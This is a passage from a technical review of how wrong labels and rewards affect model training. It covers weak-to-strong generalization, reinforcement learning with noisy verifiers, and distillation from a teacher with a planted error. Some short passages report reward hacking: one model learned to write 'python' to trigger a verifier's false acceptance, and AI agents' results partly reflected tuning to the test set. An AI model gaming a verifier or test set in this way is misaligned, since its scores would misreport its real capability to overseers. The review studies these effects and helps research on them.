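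The experiment has no arm in which all the weak labels are correct, so it does not measure the harm from either kind of error. A steeper fall in error also does not guarantee lower error at any particular n.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

Later researchers have tried to predict which of a teacher's labels are correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to do this from the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer. The network learns from questions with known answers and then scores the teacher's labels on new questions, where all the errors are the teacher's own. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

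On multiple-choice questions, a 1-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.1 per cent and its 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8 before any training. The student scored 74.7 after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9 on trusted ones and 81.2 on correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's, which gives 12 per cent for the random labels and 96 per cent for the trusted ones. Measuring from the teacher's score, as PGR does, would give 83 and 99 per cent. The untrained student's score is the better baseline for judging what the student learned from the labels, because the student was already far ahead of its teacher.

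The trusted questions differ from the rest, so the comparison with correct labels mixes the effect of better labels with the effect of different questions. For chess puzzles, the team ran arms that help separate the two effects. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles on which students of four sizes chose the best move.

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, teacher's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
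| The same, matched to the trusted puzzles in difficulty | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, teacher's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles, correct moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Unfiltered puzzles, correct moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The third and fourth rows are a natural arm and its oracle arm on the same puzzles. The teacher's moves were counted as wrong for 4.7 per cent of the trusted puzzles, and correcting them lowered the students' scores slightly. Some of these moves were not really errors, because a chess engine often rated them above the supposedly correct ones. For the largest student, the choice of puzzles raised the score by 3.7 points even when every move was correct, so removing errors is only part of why the method works. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but matching their difficulty did not help the two larger students.

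This teacher found the best move in 6.9 per cent of test puzzles, yet the largest student reached 38.1 per cent after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels. Most chess positions allow many wrong moves, so the teacher's mistakes may have been too scattered for the student to learn.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assess the student's knowledge instead of the teacher's. They train a classifier to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. They too tested the method on a teacher's natural errors. The table gives accuracy with GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student.

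| Task | Teacher | Student, weak labels | With confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best on all three tasks but still left the student 10 to 21 points below the ceiling. On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher. Both methods rely on the student's own judgement, so they can reinforce teacher errors that match mistakes it already makes, which is the danger Kaya and colleagues measured.

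In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters predicted which chat replies people prefer, and a student with 4 billion parameters trained on those labels, which again contained the teacher's natural errors. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

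One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates an instance-dependent transition matrix. It uses the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own prediction to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, then combines the two models' predictions into a corrected label. When the researchers tried this method in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it added 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The agents could score their test predictions without limit, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test set. Their best method did carry over to mathematics and coding tasks they had not used to develop it.

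### What error remains in theory

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, express the difference between imitable and other errors as an equation. They consider students that make linear predictions from fixed features and measure mean squared error. A teacher's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, with size I, and a part that it cannot, with size F. If A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels, then

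teacher's error = I + F

student's error = A + I.

The teacher's errors harm the student by exactly I, the part of the error that the student imitates. The student filters out the rest, F, but adds an error of its own, A, so it beats its teacher whenever F is larger than A. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. These results would follow, for example, if A were 2 in both cases and I were 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

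The most accurate teacher may therefore not be the best one. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can in general show which teacher is best for a given student, although a modest number of correct labels can. They tested the theory only on simulated data with constructed errors.

A student can also learn to correct its teacher's consistent mistakes if other examples show it how. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both teacher and student can use, from hard ones that only the student can use. Suppose a weak spam filter recognises the phrase "free money" but not a suspicious style of writing. It correctly labels spam that has both, and the student can learn the style from those messages. The student can then catch spam that never mentions money. The researchers found that the benefit grew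 with the share of such overlapping examples, both with real weak models and in synthetic experiments.

Theorists disagree about how much error must remain because they start from different assumptions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, for one class of simple networks, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a related setting, a student can learn at the best possible rate even when more data does not reduce its teacher's error.

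Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a less hopeful result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that the strong model can answer in several ways but uses them in the wrong proportions for the task, and that the weak labels are also biased. Training the strong model on these labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. So does label refinement, in which the strong model is shown some weakly labelled examples and generates new labels. A third procedure, which they call an oracle, does converge on the right answers from the same biased data, so the information needed is present. They describe this procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks.

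The theory assumes a particular form of error, but Somerstep and colleagues also ran a test with real weak models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from training on the weak models' answers. Refining the answers before training worked better, but not as well as training on answers from a capable model.

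## Wrong answers in reinforcement learning: mathematics and database queries

In the weak-to-strong experiments, students learned to reproduce labels that a weaker model had written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the labels only determine which of them earn a reward. Two studies in 2025 found that models still learned mathematics when many of these rewards, or even all the reference answers, were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the answers behind one of these results and found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong ones were right. After they removed those, training on wrong answers lowered a model's accuracy by 8 to 10 points. They also measured the harm from natural errors in a set of database queries.

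### How a reference answer becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model samples a group of solutions, and a program called the verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer from the dataset. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each reward r into an advantage:

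A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. In 16 attempts, the model answers 12 in two, 7 in eight, and something else in the other six. The reference answer then has the following effect.

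| Reference answer | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 7 | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 7 (the model's usual mistake) | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 345 (which the model never gives) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. An ordinary classifier learns from every wrong label, but in RLVR the model learns nothing from a problem with an inactive wrong reference, because none of its answers earn a reward.

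Wasted training problems can still substantially reduce how much a model improves. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems, replacing some of the reference answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8 per cent before training to 44.5 per cent with 10 per cent noise, but only to 36.1 per cent with 50 per cent noise.

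### The 2025 claims of robustness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| Reward | Which solutions earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answers | Those that match the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
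| Wrong answers | The same, using only problems on which that answer was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all solutions, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

They concluded that RLVR, at the scale used in open research, mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They suggested that the wrong answers helped because many were close to correct, and because the model still had to work through the problem and present an answer to match one. They warned that rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random nearly always failed with Llama and OLMo models.

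These gains are relative to the untrained model. The wrong-answer arm scored 5.0 points lower than the oracle arm, and the random-reward arm scored 7.7 points lower. The wrong-answer arm was not a matched control, though, because it used only problems that the model usually got wrong.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed rewards instead of changing the reference answers. On randomly chosen questions, they rewarded every wrong solution and no right ones. Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 5 per cent on MATH-500 before training. Its accuracy peaked at 75.85 per cent with no reversals and at 72.02 per cent with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions. Training collapsed when rewards were reversed on 50 per cent of questions.

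Lv and colleagues report that language models with strong reasoning ability are surprisingly robust to noisy rewards. They suggest that a solution with a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it still helps the model. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers, and accuracy reached 70.21 per cent before declining. They limited the claim to strong models because Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly.

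The counting argument for random flips also applies here. When rewards are reversed on 40 per cent of questions, a right solution is rewarded 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent, so right solutions keep a lead of 20 percentage points. A reversed question also rewards all wrong answers equally, so it does not train the model towards a particular one. The model rarely trained on the same question twice. The results cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions.

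Zhu and Kang object that verifiers in practice are usually fixed programs. If the reference is wrong, the same wrong answer earns a reward every time the model gives it.

### Why random rewards raised scores

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which solution is right, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from elsewhere. One source was the model's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65 per cent of its solutions used code, and these were right much more often than the others. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share above 90 per cent. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, an increase about 70 per cent as large as the gain from random rewards.

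Random rewards can strengthen such a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. When a coin toss sets the rewards, the advantages average zero, but clipping cuts off some changes more than others, which favours whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the gain no longer appeared reliably. They state in the abstract of their February 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards can occur without genuine improvement in capability.

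Other papers dispute parts of this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama, and found that the test format had probably made Qwen's starting score too low. Qwen may also have seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that Qwen could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of the text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to the survey, that paper also found gains in other model families and judged the clipping effect too small to carry a learning signal.

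A later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards were equally uninformative in both cases, so the difference came from what the prompt led the model to do. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the original gains unsettled. These results matter for measuring harm because a model's score can rise during training even if the model learned nothing from the labels.

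### Right answers in the "wrong" arm

Zhu and Kang started from the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. They found that eight in a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Checking whether the corruption took place would catch this kind of fault.

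They then checked the whole set in four stages:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer to each problem.
2. A program, Math-Verify, compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgements by hand, added any mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

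The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts GPT-5's error rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The procedure removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro in the first stage could unnecessarily remove a wrong answer, but that would only shrink the dataset.

The first sample fits poorly with the final figure. If 16.4 per cent of the answers were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about one time in a hundred. The sample may have been unusual by chance, or the procedure may have missed some correct answers. If it missed some, results from the cleaned set still understate the harm from wrong answers.

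### Four arms on mathematics problems

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong answers and on three other kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500 and on two years of problems from each of two American competitions, AIME and the easier AMC.

| Arm | Which solutions earn a reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those that match the correct answer | The oracle arm |
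| Wrong answers | Those that match the model's own wrong answer | 9.0 points below the oracle arm on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME, 8.5 on AMC |
| Format | Any with an answer in the required box | 1.2 to 5.6 points above the wrong-answer arm |
| Random answers | Those that match a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

The correct and wrong arms probably used the same problems. Both went through about 12,800 problems three times, in about 600 steps of 64 problems each. The AIME result is the least certain, since 10 points is six problems out of 60.

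Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong answers. The average loss rose steadily from 1.5 points at 10 per cent noise to 9.8 at 100 per cent. A loss of 1.5 points could be chance by itself, but the trend is clear. It looks quite different from the results of Lv and colleagues, where most of the damage occurred near a threshold.

The model lost under 10 points even though every reference answer was wrong, because the model also learned from rewards things that do not depend on the answer, such as using the required format. The format arm, where answers were never checked, did at least as well as the wrong-answer arm. Correct references could therefore add only a limited amount, all of which was lost when the references were wrong.

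The random arm used a different kind of random reward from that of Shao and colleagues, whose finding that random rewards raised accuracy it seems to contradict. They rewarded half of all solutions by coin toss, while a solution in the random arm had to match an arbitrary number, so most groups would have received no reward. If one solution in 16 matched by luck, its advantage would be +3.87, a strong push towards whatever the model had done in that attempt. A guessed whole number is as likely to match as a carefully worked one, and a correct fraction can never match. Training may therefore have favoured guessing over reasoning, although Zhu and Kang did not test this.

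### How much the contamination explains

Zhu and Kang say that Shao and colleagues saw large gains from supposedly wrong answers mainly because some of those answers were correct. Their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Between 10 and 100 per cent noise, the loss from noise grew by about 0.09 points for each percentage point, so putting correct answers back into 16.4 per cent of the data should recover about 1.5 points. That is less than the 4-point difference between the two studies, since the gap between correct and wrong answers on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in the earlier study and 9.0 in the later one.

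Training length may account for much of the rest. Shao and colleagues reported accuracy after 300 steps, and Zhu and Kang later trained for about 600. In their study, the model trained on wrong answers peaked around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving until about step 600. A comparison at step 300 would have shown a smaller gap.

The two studies differ even more on format rewards. In the earlier study, format rewards gained 10.3 points less than wrong answers, but in the later one they gained slightly more. A contamination effect of about 1.5 points cannot explain that reversal. A run on the uncleaned answers with the new settings would have isolated the effect of contamination, but the later study does not include one.

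The two studies partly agree, although Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings "invalid". In both, a model trained on wrong answers became more accurate than it had been before training, at least with one attempt per problem, but remained less accurate than a model trained on correct answers.

### Rewards for errors the model already favours

Zhu and Kang attribute the harm to what they call a confirmation bias loop. The wrong answers came from the same model that trained on them, so it could be rewarded for repeating its usual mistakes. Its average reward was 149 per cent higher than that of the model trained on correct answers. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, was 9 per cent lower on average, and its solutions were 5.2 to 23.9 per cent shorter.

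The damage was easier to see when each model had k attempts at a problem and one right answer was enough to solve it. For k above 1, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. It had become better at giving its most likely answer and worse at finding alternatives, as expected from the loop.

The higher reward is weaker evidence than it appears, because the dataset uses wrong answers that were chosen for how often the model already gave them, so the reward was bound to be high. To show that the match with the model's own mistakes causes the harm, an experiment would need another arm with equally wrong answers that this model gives less often, which could come from a different model.

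This is an extreme case of the overlap that Kaya and colleagues measured between wrong labels and the learner's errors. The labels are wrong on problems that the learner gets wrong, and they also give the learner's own wrong answer.

### Six hundred database queries

Zhu and Kang studied natural errors using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases. Each question comes with a reference query written by a person in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query, and rewards the model if the results match. In an invented example, the question asks how many customers placed an order, but the reference query counts the orders. A model that counts customers correctly gets no reward, while one that makes the same mistake as the annotator is rewarded.

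The researchers drew 600 training examples at random. One of them proposed a correction where necessary and another checked it independently, with a third settling disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62 per cent. The corrected set served as the oracle arm and the original as the natural arm. (File names in the appendix suggest that the corrected set had 588 examples, but a difference of 2 per cent could hardly affect the result.)

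They trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on 498 questions. An outside company had first corrected the answers to 161 of these questions. The original labels lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Chance could explain part of a 5.7-point difference in a single model, but all five models lost accuracy.

The experiment does not show how the wrong queries harmed the models. If a model never made the annotator's mistake, the wrong reference only deprived it of a useful example. If it sometimes did, the reward reinforced the mistake. Counting how often each model's queries matched the 372 wrong references before training would help to distinguish these explanations, as would adding an arm trained on only the 228 examples that needed no correction. If that arm performed the same as the natural arm, the loss of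 useful examples would be enough to explain the harm.

### A correction with the true noise rates

Several teams have tried to correct noisy rewards mathematically, much as Natarajan and colleagues corrected the loss for flipped labels. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such methods. The backward correction uses the rates at which the verifier accepts wrong solutions and rejects right ones. The forward correction uses only the second rate.

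Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, supplying the true noise rate, and four other variants of GRPO. When half of the mathematics problems had wrong answers, no method beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct answers. On the database queries, they gave the correction the noise rate of 0.62. It did not help consistently and made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse. Models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected labels.

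The method fails here because the verifier's errors depend on the reference. It rejects nearly every right query when the reference is wrong, but accepts nearly every one when the reference is correct. The average rejection rate of 62 per cent therefore doesn't match the rate on any question, and it can't be used to identify the wrong references. If the verifier instead rejected right queries at random 62 per cent of the time, they would still earn more than wrong ones on every question, and a correction could allow for the lost rewards.

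The correction can work when its assumptions hold. In Gupta and Joshi's test, the verifier wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, and the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent. When the reference answer is wrong, replacing it seems more promising. Yang and colleagues replace a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent during training. With 50 per cent inactive noise, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent. However, they injected that noise themselves and did not test the method on human errors.

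### Whether the synthetic result transfers

Zhu and Kang conclude that the effect of noise in their synthetic experiments "transfers directly to realistic domains". Wrong labels lowered accuracy in both the mathematics and the database experiments, but a stronger claim would require testing synthetic noise on the database queries at the same noise rate, which they did not do.

The sizes of the losses cannot make up for the missing evidence. A straight line through the mathematics results gives a loss of about 6 points at 62 per cent noise, near the low end of the range of losses for database queries. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and numbers of examples, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

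The wrong mathematics answers were also natural errors. Researchers selected them from a model's actual mistakes so that every label was wrong, much as Wei and colleagues selected crowd workers' mistakes for their "worst" set. Only the random whole numbers came from an injection rule, and training on them left the model worse than before. Both experiments therefore compare correct labels with natural errors, made by a model in the mathematics experiment and by people in the database one, so neither tests whether injected errors predict the harm from natural ones.

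The corrected database examples would make such a test fairly easy to run. One synthetic arm could replace the 372 corrected queries with queries that answer other questions, which would be mostly inactive errors. Another could replace them with the model's own wrong queries, which would be active errors. If the human errors did about as much harm as the errors in only one of these arms, researchers would know which kind to inject in future.

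Such a test would also have to distinguish wrong labels from wrong rewards. In the example with 16 attempts, the reference 7 gives ten solutions the wrong reward (eight 7s and two 12s), but the reference 345 gives only two solutions the wrong reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that trained on its own majority answers. At the start, only 37 per cent of those labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were, because most wrong solutions did not match the wrong label. A label noise rate of 40 per cent therefore does not mean that 40 per cent of rewards are reversed.

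### A threshold for noisy verifiers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows learning or changes the outcome. Their theory depends on two quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right solutions that earn a reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that do. The difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR.

This is the correct label's lead from the counting argument with two classes, so J is 0.2 when 40 per cent of rewards are reversed. If p is the share of the model's solutions to a problem that are wrong, the theory gives

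dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero. When J is zero, p drifts, and when J is negative, wrong solutions take over. Any positive J eventually leads to the same result as perfect rewards, so the noise affects only the speed.

A verifier that sometimes rejects right solutions can slow learning severely. If it never rejects them, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it sometimes does, p falls only in proportion to 1/t, so ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

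Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by injecting noise while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training ended long before the noisy runs could match the accuracy reached without noise. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy at J = 0.3 was 16.0 per cent when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 per cent when most accepted incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 per cent without noise.

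Wrong reference answers can push J below zero on some problems while the average stays high. In the example with 16 attempts, a reference of 7 rewards none of the right solutions and eight of the 14 wrong ones, so J is −0.57. A reference of 345 gives a J of zero. If a tenth of the problems had a J of −0.57 and the rest had correct references, the average J would be 0.84, far above the threshold, but the model would still learn the wrong answers to that tenth. This fits Zhu and Kang's finding that harm grows steadily with the number of wrong answers rather than starting at a threshold.

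The results also show a limit of the theory. When every reference was one of the model's own mistakes, J was presumably negative on nearly all the training problems, yet accuracy on MATH-500 ended higher than it started. The equation tracks right and wrong solutions to one problem at a time, so it leaves out habits that carry over to other problems, such as presenting the answer properly.

### Later experiments with imperfect verifiers

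Gupta and Joshi resolve Lv and colleagues' disagreement with Zhu and Kang by distinguishing random reversals from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. Later experiments support this distinction but show that how the random errors are generated also matters.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks with three tests each. They injected 10 per cent noise in four ways and drew new errors every time the model saw a task. The scores are the average percentage of tests passed, minus small penalties for bad formatting.

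| What the noise reverses | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| All results for a whole group of programs | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| All results for one program | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 85.2 |

Errors that covered a whole group did almost no harm, while errors within a group lowered the final score by 2 to 3 points, though most of these arms had only two seeds. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions, reasoning that reversing single solutions would hardly matter, but in this experiment reversing whole questions did less harm.

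Normalisation within the group may explain the difference. If all eight programs in a group are right and the noise reverses all their rewards, the rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If the noise reverses only one reward, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is right.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass, which introduced natural errors. Peak scores were 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single run. Whether an imperfect verifier is "good enough" evidently depends on the verifier. The range of injected noise that did little harm here would have been a poor guide to the effect of the smaller judge's errors.

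Natural rejections of correct answers also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics verifier had rejected, of which 38.5 per cent were correct. Repairing such rejections during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46 per cent.

Injected errors can do far more damage than natural ones if the model can learn to trigger them. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the verifier wrongly accepted solutions containing "python", because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

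In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether natural errors do similar damage. The natural-error arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three for each of 250 Python tasks. The other arm instead used about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times in each arm and set the main criteria before seeing the results. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than in the other arm, with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss.

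The extra tests were imperfect. Zhang judged that only about half of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were wrong. The original tests still rewarded many wrong programs, and the same wrong program would have passed them every time.

These errors probably did so little harm because correct programs still pass weak tests and earn the reward, so J can stay positive on a task even when some wrong programs also pass. In BIRD, by contrast, correct queries lose the reward when the reference query is wrong, which can push J to zero or below. The wrong programs that passed the tests also had little in common. In the largest category of false rewards, all 55 were different, so the model had no single exploit to learn.

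## Distillation: planting a known error in the teacher

In the reinforcement learning experiments, a verifier gave each solution a single reward. Distillation gives the student much more detailed guidance, because a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token. The student can therefore pick up a single bad habit from a teacher whose answers are otherwise good. To test when this happens, *ErrOPD* trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20 per cent of their outputs, an error their students almost never made. Within 42 training steps, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points under one way of comparing student with teacher, and by less than 0.05 points under the other.

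### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The simplest kind of distillation fine-tunes the student on text that the teacher wrote. The student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, and one early mistake can lead to others. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had the student write the answers and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Researchers call this on-policy distillation ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that acts).

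Suppose that, after some text, the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It has two directions, each a sum over all the tokens in the vocabulary:

forward KL = Σ q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)]

reverse KL = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student rarely produces a token that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens that the student produces but the teacher rarely does. If the teacher ends a list early 20 per cent of the time and the student does so 0.07 per cent of the time, forward KL at that point is 0.95 and reverse KL is 0.22.

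Both are zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that can match its teacher should therefore eventually copy the error in either direction, though the time it takes can differ.

### The planted error

The task in ErrOPD was to score eight items, such as products found by a shopping search, and return a list with an ID and a score for each. To introduce the error, the team cut each of the teacher's training lists after the seventh item with 20 per cent probability. They then trained students from four model families for 42 steps of 128 prompts, with five seeds per arm, and sampled four answers to each of about 200 new prompts. The table shows the rise in the share of lists that ended one item early.

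| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL | Rise with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 19.4% | 13.4 points | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 19.6 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 19.7 points | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 16.4 points | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 14.8 points | −0.1 |
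| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 23.4 points | 0 |

The same split appeared when teachers repeated an ID in the middle of the list and when they made either of two errors in SQL database queries. One SQL teacher wrote queries for two results where the question called for one. The other sometimes added the sentence "This query returns the requested information" after the query.

Students trained with forward KL on the second SQL teacher also kept writing after the query in 25.2 per cent of answers, but they never wrote the teacher's sentence. Similarly, when the planted error was a false ID ten tokens long, students stopped copying the real ID but did not write the false one. In on-policy distillation, a student is trained on the later tokens of an error only after it has written the first ones itself. Within this budget, students trained with forward KL learned to depart from the correct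 output but not to write the rest of the error.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Forward and reverse KL could differ for reasons mostly unrelated to the planted error. The table lists the main controls and their results for Qwen3.

| Other explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The arms had different students, data or training time | Both arms used the same starting checkpoint, teacher, prompts, optimiser and number of steps | Forward KL transmitted more in every pair of runs |
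| Distillation makes students end lists early whatever the teacher does | A clean teacher, trained on uncut lists | No early endings with reverse KL |
| The student cannot learn the error in 42 steps | Plain fine-tuning on the faulty teacher's text, with the same start and budget | A rise of 10.1 points |
| Reverse KL makes smaller changes to the model | A tenfold learning rate, at which reverse KL made slightly larger changes than forward KL | A rise of 0.1 points, against 22.9 with forward KL |
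| The student never happens to sample the error, so the teacher never grades it | Reverse KL calculated over all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary instead of the sampled one | Two early endings in 4,000 answers |

Reverse KL did train the students. It brought the Qwen3 student about 9 per cent closer to its teacher outside the decision to end the list, mostly in the scores the student gave the items. At that decision, the distance fell by less than 1 per cent, compared with 72 to 80 per cent under forward KL.

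The final score for the step-size control does not reflect errors that appeared earlier in training. At the tenfold learning rate, the error appeared in five of eight reverse-KL runs and had mostly receded by step 42. In one run, it was in half of the test answers at step 28. A separate test did not use Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales every update. It used one learning rate, chosen to keep each arm's steps about as large as before. In this test, forward KL raised the error rate by 22.2 points. Two reverse-KL runs produced no errors in 1,600 answers, but a third became unstable and wrote lists that never ended.

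The clean teacher was a control for reverse KL. Forward KL transmitted 1.2 points of error when the teacher erred in 2 per cent of its answers, 4.1 points at 8 per cent and 62.8 points at 78 per cent. For forward KL, this increase is better evidence that the error came from the teacher. Reverse KL transmitted almost nothing at any of these rates.

### Why a rare error spreads slowly

After the seventh item, the student can end the list or continue it. Let p be the student's probability of ending it and q the teacher's, and write logit p for the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. If training could adjust this one decision by itself, a small step of size η would change the student's log-odds by

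forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2η · p(1 − p) · (logit q − logit p).

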